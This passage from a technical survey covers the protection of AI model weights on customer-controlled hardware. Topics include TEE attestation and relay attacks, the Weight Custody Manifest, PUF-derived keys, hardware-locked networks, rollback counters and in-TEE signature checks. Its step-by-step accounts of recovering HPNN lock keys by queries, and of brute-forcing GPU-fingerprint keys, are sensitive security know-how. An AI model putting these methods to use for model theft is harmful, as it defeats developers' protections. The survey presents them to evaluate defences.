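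*Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (Li, Ma and Yan, 2026) describes a fuller version, built on rented Google Cloud servers. It combines a public language model with a private LoRA adapter, a small set of weight changes that specialises the model for a task. The adapter's owner keeps it encrypted and releases the key only after attestation. The hash in the report covers the nonce, the server's public key for TLS (the protocol that encrypts web connections), a session number, the workload's name, a hash of the boot log and the role of the party requesting the report. Including the role should prevent anyone from obtaining the adapter's key by reusing a report made for a client, who sends only prompts. The hash is 64 bytes long and exactly fills the space that a TDX report provides.

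*PRA-TLS* (2026) instead detects relays by checking that two programs run on the same machine. Programs in one machine's TEE can derive the same secret key, while a program on another machine derives a different one. One program encrypts the broker's nonce under this key, and another tries to decrypt it. If someone has relayed the request to a second machine, the decryption fails.

### When the temporary key leaks

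Putting a public key in the report is useful only while the private key stays secret. In *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026) describe a weakness that attackers can exploit if the private key leaks. They found it with ProVerif, a program that searches security protocols for attacks. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, a US government record of the flaw, versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 of the confidential-computing product Cocos AI tied the report to a temporary key but not to the TLS connection. An attacker who extracted that key could relay the report and pose as the protected machine. OSV's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) rates the flaw's severity at 7.5 out of 10, even though the attack is complex and needs local access.

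*Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems*, by the researchers who discovered the problem, traces it to evidence that is not tied to the connection through a TLS exporter. An exporter is a value that both ends of a connection calculate from that connection's secrets. If server A puts the exporter value for its connection to B in the report, the relay fails even if B has stolen A's temporary key, because the broker's connection to B has a different value. Other products may have similar faults. *Intra-handshake Attestation* (2026), a draft that Sardar's findings prompted, records that a second vendor, Edgeless Systems, published a high-severity advisory on 29 July 2026.

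*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains why the lifetime of the key matters. Many designs tie the report to the private key that proves the server's identity. An attacker who steals that key can set up a false server on ordinary equipment and keep using it for as long as the key remains valid. The paper's system, TLSLatch, ties the report to a value that the server generates for one connection only, so a stolen identity key is not enough to do this.

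This extra protection matters less for model keys than for customers' prompts, because prompts arrive continually and a stolen identity key could expose all the later ones. A model key arrives only once, and an attacker who can read a temporary key in a TEE's memory can probably read the model key there a moment later. Anyone who has the temporary private key can also open the sealed model key, whichever connection carried it. The sensible precaution is to use each temporary key for a single release and then delete it.

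### The Weight Custody Manifest

OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM) in September 2026 as an open specification for this kind of exchange, with a software kit and tests. WCM is still a developer preview. OPAQUE's Imran Siddique describes the procedure in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*.

The manifest is a file that identifies the encrypted weights and states the conditions for unlocking them. It lists the approved measurements of the serving software, the program that loads the model and answers requests, and specifies what hardware evidence the key broker must receive. Two parties sign it: the builder, who made the model and approves the serving software, and the custodian, who runs the key broker.

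The broker needs to have a model key before it can seal it. A builder who lets the customer act as custodian therefore gives the customer the key, unless the broker runs in protected hardware. *C8s* (2026), a design for Kubernetes, which is software for running programs across groups of servers, avoids this by keeping the key on a service run by the owner of the weights. An intermediary in the cluster checks each request and forwards the report and public key to the owner's service, which can still refuse. If the owner's key server can't encrypt keys for individual workloads, the intermediary proves its own identity by attestation and receives the readable key. This is easier to set up, but the owner then also has to trust the intermediary with the key.

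With WCM, the serving software first asks the broker for a single-use challenge. The evidence from the processor, and from the GPU if the manifest requires it, ties together the challenge, the measurement and a temporary public key. Pogorelec reports that the broker then checks the certificate chains, signatures, revocation status and freshness before it seals the model key to that workload. If anything fails to match, the broker doesn't send the key.

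The broker also stores the identity of the agreed manifest in advance and ignores any other manifest that a requester supplies. This is necessary because anyone can write a manifest that approves their own software and sign it with keys they have just made, and the signatures will be valid.

Siddique demonstrates the decision with a small public example, which he ran with version 0.28.2 of the kit. The program created a manifest, signed it with builder and custodian keys, and registered it with the broker. It then made two requests, each with a fresh challenge. The first contained the approved measurement, and the broker released the key. The second contained a different measurement, representing modified serving software, and the broker withheld the key and returned the reason "measurement not in accepted_measurements".

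The example shows that the code compares measurements correctly, which is the easiest part of the procedure to get right. The broker and the workload run in one ordinary Python process, without protected hardware. The attestation evidence is synthetic, and the key is a placeholder that decrypts nothing. The example also leaves out sealed delivery, the part that defeats relay attacks.

The public test suite is broader. It has 91 cases on four levels (32, 37, 12 and 10), and the kit passes them all. The cases cover the manifest's signatures, the release decision, the handling of the key after release and the records for models derived from other models. But the certificates at the top of each chain are synthetic too, and the suite skips the cryptographic checks on GPU evidence. Siddique calls the suite a self-test and says it is not independent certification.

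OPAQUE also says it has run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 GPU and on separate AMD and Intel servers in the Azure and Google clouds. If so, the procedure works with real chips from three makers. But the AMD and Intel servers belonged to cloud companies, and WCM is meant for machines that the customer controls, so anyone planning to rely on it would have to repeat the test on the machines they intend to use. OPAQUE also reports that two independent builds of the kit gave identical output across 5,948 files. This helps a builder confirm that the published program matches its source code, but doesn't show that the program is secure.

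### A refusal on real hardware

Li and colleagues saw a similar refusal by accident on a real TDX server. Before one of their experiments, an automatic update changed three entries in the server's boot menu. The adapter owner's verifier rejected the boot log because it no longer matched the approved one, and withheld the key, although the hardware and firmware were fully up to date by Intel's standards and there had been no attack.

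The check worked as the owner intended, but it also stopped a legitimate customer from loading the adapter. To prevent this, the system's operator has to approve new measurements before each update reaches the servers. A looser policy would avoid some interruptions, but someone would then have to decide which changes are harmless. Even a change to the boot menu can alter which kernel starts or what protections it uses.

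In normal operation on another server, both parties' verifiers accepted fresh reports in 144 sessions across 12 restarts. After the key arrived, the service took from 9 seconds for a model with 0.6 billion parameters to 29 seconds for one with 8 billion to decrypt the adapter and get ready. A broker checks a report in milliseconds, which adds little to the wait.

### What a good report leaves open

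A program can match an approved measurement and still be unsafe. Siddique gives the example of an approved serving application with a function for exporting weights. Attestation doesn't remove that function, and the hardware will protect the application while it copies the weights out. The builder therefore has to check each version of the software for every way weights or keys could leave. Li and colleagues acknowledge that attestation also doesn't limit what an attacker can infer by timing the protected software or watching how it uses shared parts of the processor.

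Software that has passed the check can also load the wrong files. If a program confirms that a model file is correct and then reopens it by name, whoever controls the storage can swap the file between the two steps. Li and colleagues prevent this by passing the checked bytes from memory directly to the program that runs the model.

Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* (2026) asks organisations to collect evidence of provenance as well as attestation before releasing any key. Provenance is a record of where the weights and other components came from and how they were built. Both kinds of evidence are needed because an attacker could alter a model that an approved machine then loads, or compromise the machine that runs a genuine model. A signature on a component may not be enough, because an attacker could have tampered with the computer that built it. Microsoft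 therefore treats the build system as another machine to attest, and repeats this step back through the chain until it reaches hardware that the verifier accepts.

WCM is narrower than Microsoft's guidance but more detailed. Its manifest can optionally link to a separate signature that records the model's origin. Microsoft's guidance covers the prompts, stored documents and software tools that influence a model, and it addresses customers' concerns about tampering as well as developers' concerns about theft. But it describes only a pattern, leaving the file formats and tests to whoever builds the system. Under both, a machine must keep renewing its permission to use a key, because its software can change after the check.

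Checking a device is harder at a site without a network connection. Microsoft says such sites must verify machines locally and should postpone risky operations if the hardware cannot provide acceptable evidence. A developer who distrusts the customer would therefore have to place a broker holding the model key inside the customer's building. The broker would need protected hardware that the developer had attested beforehand, and while offline it could not receive notice that the chip maker had revoked a certificate.

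Microsoft recommends physical controls for anything that measurement cannot detect. These controls can keep out burglars and visiting technicians, but they do little against a customer who owns the building unless the developer or a trusted contractor controls access to the machine.

Someone with physical access to some kinds of server may be able to extract the attestation key. A broker cannot tell a signature made by the chip from one made by a thief with the chip's key, a limit that Pogorelec stresses in her report on WCM. The thief can write a report with the approved measurements, the current nonce and their own public key, and the broker will then seal the model key to that public key. Tying the public key to the report gives no protection, because the report itself is false. Revoking the chip's certificate works only after someone notices the theft.

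Sakurai's *TEE Anchor* makes a stolen attestation key less useful by restricting which chips a verifier accepts. The chip maker's certificates tie each attestation key to the identifier of one processor, so a report forged with a stolen key still identifies the chip the key came from. The organisation that runs the machines signs a list of its own chip identifiers, and the verifier rejects reports from any other chip. This check took about 5 milliseconds. The organisation can also remove a machine from the list without waiting for the chip maker. Intel offers a similar scheme, Platform Ownership Endorsements, for its own processors.

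The scheme assumes that attackers have no physical access to the listed machines. That is reasonable if a bank wants to be sure its data stays in a cloud company's guarded data centre, but not if a developer suspects the bank, which can physically access every machine on the list. Even then, the list would help the developer, because a thief could not request models with a key extracted from an unlisted used server. If a customer's key turned up in a forged request, the developer would also know which machine it came from.

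## Can the chip itself serve as the key?

A secret stored in fuses or on a server is held in memory, where a thief may find it. A physically unclonable function (PUF) is a circuit that lets a device rebuild its key from the chip's own manufacturing irregularities, so the key doesn't have to be stored while the power is off. Some researchers have instead altered the models so that they give good answers only on a chip with the right secret or on the right kind of chip. PUFs are a reasonable answer to the storage problem. The altered models have a poorer record, because attackers have recovered the secret of the best-known design and can often retrain the others.

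### Rebuilding a key from a noisy chip

Two chips made to the same design never match exactly. *Hardware-Rooted PUF Fingerprinting for Device-Level Traceability in Knowledge Distillation* (Lyu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes several circuits that turn these differences into bits. An SRAM PUF reads the values that ordinary on-chip memory cells happen to take when the power comes on. A ring-oscillator PUF counts the pulses from two supposedly identical oscillators and outputs 1 if the first is faster.

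The input to a PUF is called a challenge, and may select which circuits to compare. The output is the response. The same challenge should always give the same response, but heat, voltage changes and ageing flip some of the bits. Lyu and colleagues cite error rates of about 1% to 5%. A single wrong bit makes a key useless, so the device needs a way to correct errors. A simple method works like this:

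1. Before the device ships, the manufacturer enrols it by sending a challenge and recording the response $r$.
2. The manufacturer picks a random key and repeats each of its bits several times, which gives a longer string $w$.
3. The device stores $h = w \oplus r$, called helper data, where $\oplus$ gives 1 wherever two bits differ and 0 wherever they agree.
4. When the device needs the key, it repeats the challenge, gets a slightly different response $r'$, and computes $h \oplus r'$. The result is $w$ with an error wherever $r'$ differs from $r$.
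5. A majority vote among the copies of each bit removes most of the errors.

The helper data can stay in ordinary memory, because without the response it looks random.

Suppose 10% of the response bits flip, independently of one another, and the key has 256 bits. Without correction, the device would rebuild the key about twice in a trillion attempts. With five copies of each bit, a vote goes wrong only if at least three copies flip:

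$$p_5 = \sum_{i=3}^{5} \binom{5}{i}\, 0.1^i\, 0.9^{5-i} \approx 0.00856.$$

An error rate below 1% per bit looks acceptable, but all 256 votes have to be right. The device therefore fails to rebuild the key with probability

$$1 - (1 - 0.00856)^{256} \approx 0.89.$$

Using fifteen copies of each bit reduces the failure rate to about 0.9% but requires 3,840 PUF bits for a 256-bit key. At the error rates that Lyu and colleagues cite, the failure rate with five copies would be 26% for 5% errors and 0.25% for 1% errors. Practical designs use more efficient codes than repetition.

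Adding copies also weakens security if the PUF is biased. If 60% of its response bits are 1, an attacker who reads the helper data can find the majority value in each group of bits and guess the opposite. The guess is right 68% of the time with five copies and 79% with fifteen. Lyu and colleagues warn more generally that bias, correlation and unstable bits may leave a nominal 10-bit PUF with only about 8 effective bits.

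Any program that can send the PUF its challenge and read the helper data can rebuild the key, so the device still has to block the normal world from accessing the PUF. Since every chip has its own key, a developer with many customers would use each chip's key to encrypt a shared model key.

### Encrypting weights with a PUF key

*Device-Bind Key-Storageless Hardware AI Model IP Protection* (Pan, Dong and colleagues, 2022) combines a PUF with a lightweight form of encryption borrowed from image processing. During registration, the provider sends the device a series of challenges over a secure channel and records the responses. When the device later requests a model, the provider picks one challenge, and each side uses a hash to prove that it knows the response. The provider then encrypts the model with that response as the key. The device rebuilds the key and decrypts each layer just before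 using it.

The encryption has two repeated steps. The permute step shuffles a layer's weights into a new order, and the diffuse step adds or subtracts a different number from each weight. Both take their numbers from chaotic formulas, such as

$$s_{i+1} = \lambda s_i (1 - s_i),$$

in which a tiny change to the starting value soon produces an entirely different sequence. The key sets the starting values.

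Pan and colleagues tested the encryption on image classifiers in TensorFlow, a software toolkit, and report no measurements from a PUF. VGG-16, a 16-layer network, correctly classified 93.59% of images on CIFAR-10, a standard test with ten classes. Once encrypted, its accuracy fell to about 10%, the same as guessing. A smaller convolutional network fell from 99.32% to about 10% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

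Pan and colleagues then gave the thief 10% of the training data to retrain the encrypted small network, and its accuracy on MNIST rose to 96.02%. But digits are easy to learn, and a new network trained on the same 6,000 images might do as well. The paper doesn't make that comparison, so we can't tell from this result whether the encrypted weights helped the thief.

The tests are more informative about encrypting only part of a model, which saves decryption time. Encrypting just the first layer of the small network, 320 weights, reduced its accuracy on MNIST to 32.21%, but retraining on 1% of the data brought it back to 93.87%. VGG-16 fell lower, to 11.12% on CIFAR-10, with only its first layer encrypted. Retraining on 1% of the data raised it to 30.06%, compared with 14.71% when 15 layers were encrypted. Low accuracy straight after the theft is therefore a poor measure of how well partial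 encryption protects a model, since the thief still has the unencrypted layers in trained form.

The design has two further weaknesses on paper. Pan and colleagues define the helper data as the PUF response after error-correcting coding and reordering, with nothing secret mixed in. If a device stores it in that form, anyone who copies it can decode the key without the chip. The formulas also waste most of the key. Five numbers control the whole encryption, and each comes from combining a group of key bits with $\oplus$ and dividing by the size of the group. If $\oplus$ has its usual meaning, each group yields one of two values, so there are only $2^5 = 32$ possible settings. Even if Pan and colleagues meant ordinary addition, a 256-bit key gives at most

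$$65^2 \times 43^3 \approx 3.4 \times 10^8$$

settings, the equivalent of a 28-bit key. A thief could try them all.

Neither fault lies in the PUF. A developer could mask the helper data as described above and encrypt with AES. Pan and colleagues avoid AES because they consider it slow, but they report no timings, and AES decryption took up little of the loading time that Zhu and colleagues measured. *Deep-Lock* (2020) uses parts of AES in its encryption. In tests on three small image classifiers, the largest with 1.25 million parameters, the right key preserved accuracy and wrong keys reduced it to the level of random guessing.

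### One array for the key and the network

A resistive memory cell stores a value as electrical resistance, and its manufacturing variations can supply a key. Singh, Zahoor and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated Architecture for Neural Networks and Security Primitives using RRAM Crossbar*, propose to make the key and run the network on the same cells. They arrange the cells in a crossbar, a grid with one cell wherever a row wire crosses a column wire. If $V_i$ is the voltage on row $i$ and $G_{ij}$ is the conductance of a cell (the inverse of its resistance), the current leaving column $j$ is

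$$I_j = \sum_i V_i G_{ij}.$$

This is the weighted sum that each artificial neuron needs, and the grid computes it for all columns at once.

To make a key, the device applies a pulse that switches each cell with about 50% probability. It then applies the challenge as voltages on the rows and turns each column's current into a 0 or a 1. The device uses the key to decrypt the weights and writes them into the same cells, overwriting the pattern that produced the key.

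Singh and colleagues report that the responses were 100% repeatable without error correction, and that the responses of different devices differed in 47.78% of their bits (the ideal is 50%). For the network, they carried out a multiplication on a 16-by-16 grid, where variations between cells caused errors to build up in the output. They expect special training to overcome this, but give no accuracy for a complete network. They also don't say whether they measured a manufactured grid or simulated one. They name the cell's materials precisely, but describe its variations as changes in radius, length and oxygen content, which sound like simulation settings.

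The perfect repeatability seems inconsistent with the procedure. Because storing the weights erases the pattern, the device has to apply the switching pulse again whenever it needs the key. Singh and colleagues also use that pulse as a random-number generator, which is supposed to give a new pattern each time. The same pulse can't both restore the key and generate random numbers. They may have measured repeatability without resetting the cells in between, but they don't explain. Resistive memory also keeps its contents when the power goes off, so the decrypted weights would stay in the grid until something overwrote them.

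### Networks with a secret in the arithmetic

HPNN, the 2020 design whose key later researchers attacked, never has to decrypt its weights, because it puts the secret into the computation. A selected neuron with inputs $x$, weights $A$ and bias $b$ computes

$$z = (-1)^K (Ax + b),$$

where $K$ is one bit of a key in the hardware. If $K$ is 1, the chip flips the sign of the sum. It then applies the ReLU function, which passes positive values on and replaces negative ones with zero. The developer trains the network with the key in place, so the weights are right only for that key. They can stay in ordinary memory, where the owner may read them.

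HPNN needs somewhere secure to store its key, such as a TPM, which cheaper devices often lack. *RBNN* (2021) instead proposes using an SRAM PUF for its own key-locked networks.

Researchers at Northwestern University broke HPNN in 2024 without opening the chip. Li, Zhao and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Security of Logic Locking on Deep Neural Networks*, assume an attacker who has the locked weights and can send chosen inputs to a working device. The attack proceeds layer by layer:

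1. On a local copy of the network, the attacker finds an input for which a chosen neuron's sum $Ax + b$ is exactly zero.
2. The attacker calculates a tiny change to the input that raises this sum, say to 0.01, and leaves every other sum in the layer alone.
3. The attacker sends both inputs to the device. If $K$ is 0, ReLU passes on the 0.01 and the device's output changes. If $K$ is 1, the chip turns the sum into $-0.01$, ReLU replaces it with zero, and the output stays the same.
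4. The attacker also tries the opposite change, as a check, and then moves to the next neuron.

In some layers no input change affects one neuron alone. There the attacker treats the unknown bits as adjustable numbers between $-1$ and 1 and fits them to the device's answers. Before moving to the next layer, the attacker tests the recovered bits against the device and corrects any mistakes. Li, Zhao and colleagues recovered every bit of every key they tested, on an ordinary workstation with one graphics card. Their results for the longest key on each network were:

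| Network | Key length | Accuracy with the right key | Average accuracy with wrong keys | Time to recover the key | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer network (MNIST) | 128 bits | 98.1% | 7.5% | 0.35 seconds | 444 |
| LeNet (MNIST) | 128 bits | 99.0% | 16.4% | 10 seconds | 1,464 |
| ResNet-18 (CIFAR-10) | 196 bits | 95.2% | 94.9% | 21 minutes | 122,744 |
| Vision transformer (CIFAR-10) | 196 bits | 98.9% | 98.0% | 1 hour 52 minutes | 95,808 |

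The accuracy with wrong keys is as damaging to the scheme as the attack is. On the two larger networks, a thief could pick a key at random and lose less than one percentage point of accuracy. With a longer key, a wrong guess might lower a large network's accuracy more, but the attack would presumably recover the longer key too, given more time.

The same group later tried to design a better lock in *LLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which found that HPNN did little damage to language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. LLA identifies the few internal values that most affect such a model's output, spreads their influence over a larger set of values, and shuffles that set in groups of 16. The published weights match the shuffled order, which only a chip with the key can produce. Wrong keys made all four test models unusable, and a 7,168-bit key added less than 0.1% to the arithmetic.

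LLA also resisted attack better. Within a two-hour limit, the attacker restored at most 86% of the shuffled values to their places when LLA protected 256 of them, and at most 38% when it protected 8,192. But Li, Zhao and colleagues ran these experiments on a workstation and have not reported building the chip. They concede that an attacker with enough computing power could train a replacement for the one block containing the lock.

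An easier attack may be possible when a developer has adapted a public model, as many do. The rotation that LLA uses to spread the values is part of the published model. A thief could apply that rotation to the public weights and match the resulting rows with those of the locked weights. This should reveal the shuffle unless the adaptation changed the block greatly. Li, Zhao and colleagues don't report testing this.

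In *Older and Wiser*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2024) age the circuits of existing chips at random and fine-tune the network to suit them, which avoids designing a new chip. They report nearly the original accuracy on authorised chips and only 10% on others.

### Locking a model to a kind of hardware

Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues (2024), in *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware*, go further and use differences that already exist between commercial chips. Some chips handle 4-bit or 8-bit numbers efficiently and others don't. Some can skip zeros, so they run faster after pruning, which sets a model's least important weights to zero. Clifford and colleagues train a model to work well in the form that suits the authorised chip and badly in the form that a thief's chip would need. For pruning, they minimise

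$$L(p_1) + \lambda\big(\epsilon - L(p_2)\big)^2,$$

where $L(p)$ is the model's error when a fraction $p$ of its weights is zero. The first term keeps the error low at the permitted level $p_1$, and the second pushes the error at the forbidden level $p_2$ up towards a high target $\epsilon$. The constant $\lambda$ balances the two. A similar formula makes a model resist quantization, which stores the weights in fewer bits.

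A soft lock still lets the model run on other devices. A hard lock encrypts the model's weights with a key derived from a hardware fingerprint, such as the number of clock cycles a GPU takes to add numbers repeatedly.

| Lock | Model and task | Accuracy as authorised | Accuracy otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against pruning 25% of the weights | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 93% | 10% |
| Against pruning 25% of the weights | BERT, judging whether a review is positive | 93% | 50% |
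| 16-bit floating-point model, against 8-bit integers | ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 91% | 10% |
| 8-bit integer model, against 8-bit floating point | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 47% | 41% |
| Encryption with a fingerprint | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 95.4% | 10% |

Most of the "otherwise" scores are no better than guessing, but the lock between two 8-bit formats failed and ruined the authorised model as well. In the soft-lock tests, Clifford and colleagues imitated the formats in software instead of moving the models between chips. A thief can imitate the authorised format too. In the researchers' test on an NVIDIA A6000 with a 2.7-billion-parameter language model, the imitation roughly halved the speed, from 4,692 to 2,468 tokens per second for the pruning lock and from 3,505 to 1,865 for the quantization lock.

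The clock fingerprints do come from real GPUs, but they identify a family of chips and not a single one. The RTX 3090 and the RTX A6000 gave the same number, and so did the RTX 2080 Ti and the RTX 8000. On the older GTX 1080 Ti the number varied from one run to the next, which makes it awkward as a key. The fingerprint has at most 20 bits, so a thief has about a million possibilities to try. In Clifford and colleagues' test, each guess took 0.3 seconds of processor time with plain AES, which makes

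$$0.3 \times 2^{20} \approx 315{,}000\ \text{seconds},$$

or less than four days on one processor. They can make guessing slower by adjusting the weights before encryption so that a wrong key also produces plausible weights. The thief then has to run the model to check each guess, which raised the cost to 1.3 seconds and the total to 16 days. Larger models would take longer to check. But a thief who knows which GPU the developer chose can buy or rent one and read the fingerprint, or look it up in the table that Clifford and colleagues published.

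Other suggested fingerprints use rounding errors or the SRAM inside a GPU. The rounding errors change with the version of the machine-learning software, so an update could lock out a paying customer. The SRAM has enough variation for a 256-bit key unique to one chip, and a lock based on it would be an ordinary PUF scheme.

### Is it enough to make theft more expensive?

A thief can often get round these locks without learning the secret. *Preventing Distillation-based Attacks on Neural Network IP* (2022) argues that this is a general weakness of key-based locks on neural networks, because an attacker may prefer to bypass the lock, unlike with an ordinary circuit. Clifford and colleagues found that retraining for about five epochs (passes through the training data) undid most of the damage from a lock against 50% pruning. Locks against 5% and 25% pruning held up better, and retraining did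 not restore the full accuracy. In some cases, adding random noise to the weights recovered much of the accuracy without any data.

An attacker can also wait until the device has unlocked the model. Pan and colleagues' encryption and Clifford and colleagues' hard locks both leave decrypted weights in the device, where anyone who controls it may be able to copy them. HPNN and LLA avoid this by keeping the weights in memory locked, but the device's owner can still query the model, and queries alone were enough to defeat HPNN.

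Clifford and colleagues accept much of this. They say that none of their locks provides security alone, and they exclude attackers who have physical access to the authorised hardware. This leaves out dishonest customers, whom many developers fear most. The locks therefore defend only against outsiders who have copied the file, and are meant to make the copy expensive to use.

Whether a soft lock deters thieves depends on the model's value. A thief who has saved millions in training costs is unlikely to be put off by running the model at half speed or spending 16 days of processor time on a key. Removing the lock from a small classifier may cost more than the model is worth, but few people would steal such a model anyway. Soft locks make most sense as an addition to real encryption, for a developer whose customers all use the same unusual chip. They don't slow the model down on that chip,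 and creating one took Clifford and colleagues about an hour of GPU time.

Identifying the source of a leak may deter customers more than making the copy awkward to use. Lyu and colleagues built a ring-oscillator PUF on a Xilinx Zynq-7020 programmable chip and used its bits to shift a model's output scores slightly up or down. If someone trains a surrogate model on those scores, the surrogate learns the pattern, and the original model's owner can query it and look for the nearest match among the enrolled devices. In a test with 20 classes of image, shifts of 0.10 identified the right device every time and left the surrogate's accuracy at about 71%, the same as without them. Shifts of half that size failed to identify the right device 44% of the time. The test used segments of one chip's response to stand in for separate devices, so it doesn't show how well the method distinguishes real chips.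 The method also traces only copies trained on a device's outputs, because a thief who takes the weights themselves gets a model without the shifts.

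## How do the model, its version and its permissions stay matched over time?

A device may stay in use for ten years. In that time its maker will probably replace the model several times, update the operating system and perhaps end the customer's right to use either. Each time the device starts, it has to combine the right weights with the right computation graph, key and terms of use, and reject combinations that are no longer acceptable.

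### Joining the right parts

A model with correct weights can still give wrong answers if its supporting files are wrong. Suppose a camera in a car factory sorts welds into "good", "cracked" and "porous". The model outputs three scores, and a separate list shows which label each score belongs to. If someone swaps the first two labels, the camera will pass cracked welds. They can do this without changing the weights or having the decryption key. A language model can also give wrong answers if it is used with the wrong tokenizer.

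A developer can prevent this by listing the hash of every part in a manifest and signing the whole list with one signature. The Open Source Security Foundation's signature format for models covers weights, configuration files, tokenizers and datasets as a single unit (OpenSSF, 2025). Oesch and colleagues want each device's manifest to also cover the preprocessing, the runtime, the accelerator's settings and the allowed versions.

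Engineers worked out much of this earlier for firmware, the built-in software of small devices. *RFC 9124* (Moran, Tschofenig and Birkholz) requires each update to come with a version number, a hash and a size. Encrypted updates must also come with the information a device needs to find the key. The RFC recommends unique identifiers for the vendor and the class of device, because two companies may sell different products under the same name. An update that contains only changes also needs the hash of the version it applies to. A LoRA adapter likewise needs the hash of its base model, since it works properly only on the model it was trained for.

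Authenticated encryption can tie such details to the weights directly. Its tag can cover text that stays readable:

$$(C,\ T) = \text{Encrypt}_k(W;\ A).$$

Here $W$ is the weights, $C$ the encrypted weights, $T$ the tag, and $A$ the readable text, such as the model's identifier and version number. If someone attaches version 7's label to version 6's weights, the tag no longer matches and decryption fails. But anyone who has the key $k$ can compute a valid tag, which may include an intruder on any device authorised to run the model. Only the developer can produce the developer's signature, so a design that must keep out forged models needs the signature too.

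CryptoTensors uses both, and its signed header also holds identifiers for the keys and two policies, one for the loading software and one for the key server. Zhu and colleagues have the software go through these steps before it decrypts anything:

1. It looks for key information in the header. If there is none, it treats the file as ordinary Safetensors.
2. It fetches the public signing key from the place named in the header and checks the signature.
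3. It evaluates the local policy, which may refer to the device's identity or an attestation report.
4. If the master key is on a server, it sends the header and the device's measurements there. The server checks the signature again, evaluates the remote policy and returns the key.

The second step is safe only if the software already has a record of which signing keys to trust. The server needs its own record of those keys, just as a broker under the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM) stores the agreed manifest in advance. The local policy doesn't restrain a device's owner, because the owner can alter the software that evaluates the policy.

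Zhu and colleagues let developers encrypt only some tensors to save time. Encrypting a tenth of the tensors in an 8-billion-parameter model added about 5% to the time needed to save it. But the header has tags only for the encrypted tensors, so it appears that someone could change the others without detection. A signed hash of the entire file would make such changes detectable.

### Replaying an old version

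Suppose version 6 of the weld model misses cracks in poor light and version 7 fixes the fault. A supplier who wants to hide bad welds could then copy version 6's files back onto the camera. The old files would pass the camera's checks, because the developer did sign that manifest, the hashes match, and the wrapped key still opens the weights. A signature proves that the developer once approved a version, but not that the approval still stands. An attacker could also restore an old policy that permits more, or old software with a flaw that exposes the weights.

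The usual defence is a monotonic counter, a number in protected hardware that can go up but never down. The device uses it to store the lowest version it will accept, $c$, and loads version $v$ only if

$$v \ge c.$$

Once version 7 has started properly, the device raises $c$, the lowest version it will load, to 7, so version 6 no longer loads. Moran and colleagues require firmware manifests to include such a version number.

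The counter has to be stored where the attacker cannot restore an old value. In an ordinary file, it would go back to 6 along with everything else on the disk. Many phones and small boards have a suitable place in their flash storage, called a replay-protected memory block. It accepts a write only if the write comes with a code computed from a secret key and the current number of writes, so a recorded write fails if it is sent again. *CRISP* (2024), a design for protecting stored data in the cloud, compares this block with other counters. Intel's SGX counters were available on only some processors and were too slow and limited to be practical. TPM counters are also slow and wear out early, while the block in flash storage responds faster and lasts much longer.

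Wear hardly matters for a model that changes once a month, since ten years of updates raise the counter only 120 times. It matters more for something that changes with every use, such as the number of runs left on a prepaid licence. *Trust Management as a Service* (2020) reduces the wear in PALÆMON, a service that manages secrets for protected programs. PALÆMON starts only if the version number in its encrypted database equals the hardware counter. Suppose both are 41. PALÆMON raises the counter to 42 before it accepts any request, and updates the database to 42 when it shuts down. If someone later restores the old database, its 41 does not match the counter's 42, and PALÆMON exits. A power cut would also leave the two numbers unequal, so a camera that used this rule would need a recovery procedure that an attacker could not abuse.

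Counters also make honest mistakes harder to undo. If version 7 performs worse on one factory's steel, the factory can't go back to version 6 until the developer re-signs the old weights as version 8. Moran and colleagues let developers use the date and time as the version number, which is convenient, but a manifest wrongly dated 2099 would block correctly dated ones until that year.

### Devices that reject unapproved models

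Some device makers also want to control which models their hardware will run. *AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for a maker who sells a device with a built-in language model and fears that a reseller will replace the model. The system puts a secret signature into the model's weights, and the TEE checks for it while the model runs.

The signature averages 20 bits per layer. For layer $i$, the maker stores an input $a$, picks the bits $B_i$, and trains the layer's weights $M_i'$ together with a secret matrix $S_i$ to minimise

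$$\lvert S_i\, M_i'(a) - B_i \rvert + \alpha \lVert M_i' - M_i \rVert^2.$$

The first term makes the layer's output, multiplied by the matrix, reproduce the bits. The second keeps the weights close to their original values $M_i$, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. The maker encrypts the stored inputs and the matrices. Because each layer has its own stored input, the TEE can check one layer without running the layers before it.

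The model runs in the normal world. After every 100 tokens of output, the TEE picks layers at random (two to six, depending on the model), copies them into its own memory and runs them on the stored inputs. A single wrong bit blocks the model and resets the device. If the layers don't arrive in time, the hypervisor, a layer of software beneath the operating system, stops the model.

Zhang and colleagues tested six models from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Phi-4 families, with 1 to 15 billion parameters, in 4-bit and 8-bit versions. Every signed layer passed the checks. Unsigned versions of the same models reproduced 56% to 81% of the bits, and none of their layers passed. Signing changed accuracy by less than 0.2% on average. On an eight-core Arm processor, the checks added 8% to 9% to the time per token and about 7% to the energy.

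Random checks can miss a partly altered model. If an attacker changes $t$ of $L$ layers and the TEE checks $k$ layers in each of $r$ rounds, the chance of escaping is

$$P = \left( \binom{L-t}{k} \Big/ \binom{L}{k} \right)^{r}.$$

If each round checks four of Qwen3-8B's 36 layers, an attacker who changes four layers has a 0.7% chance of escaping detection for ten rounds. By the same formula, an attacker who changes only one layer has a 31% chance.

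Zhang and colleagues tested replacement by retraining an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. When they retrained four layers, those four failed the check, and when they retrained the whole model, every layer failed. Another of their tests suggests that smaller edits might pass. They signed the smallest Llama model, then rounded its weights to fewer bits without repairing the signature. Rounding alters nearly every weight, yet 87.5% of the layers still passed. If the TEE compared a hash of each sampled layer with a signed list, it would detect any change to those layers, but Zhang and colleagues do not compare their method with this simpler one.

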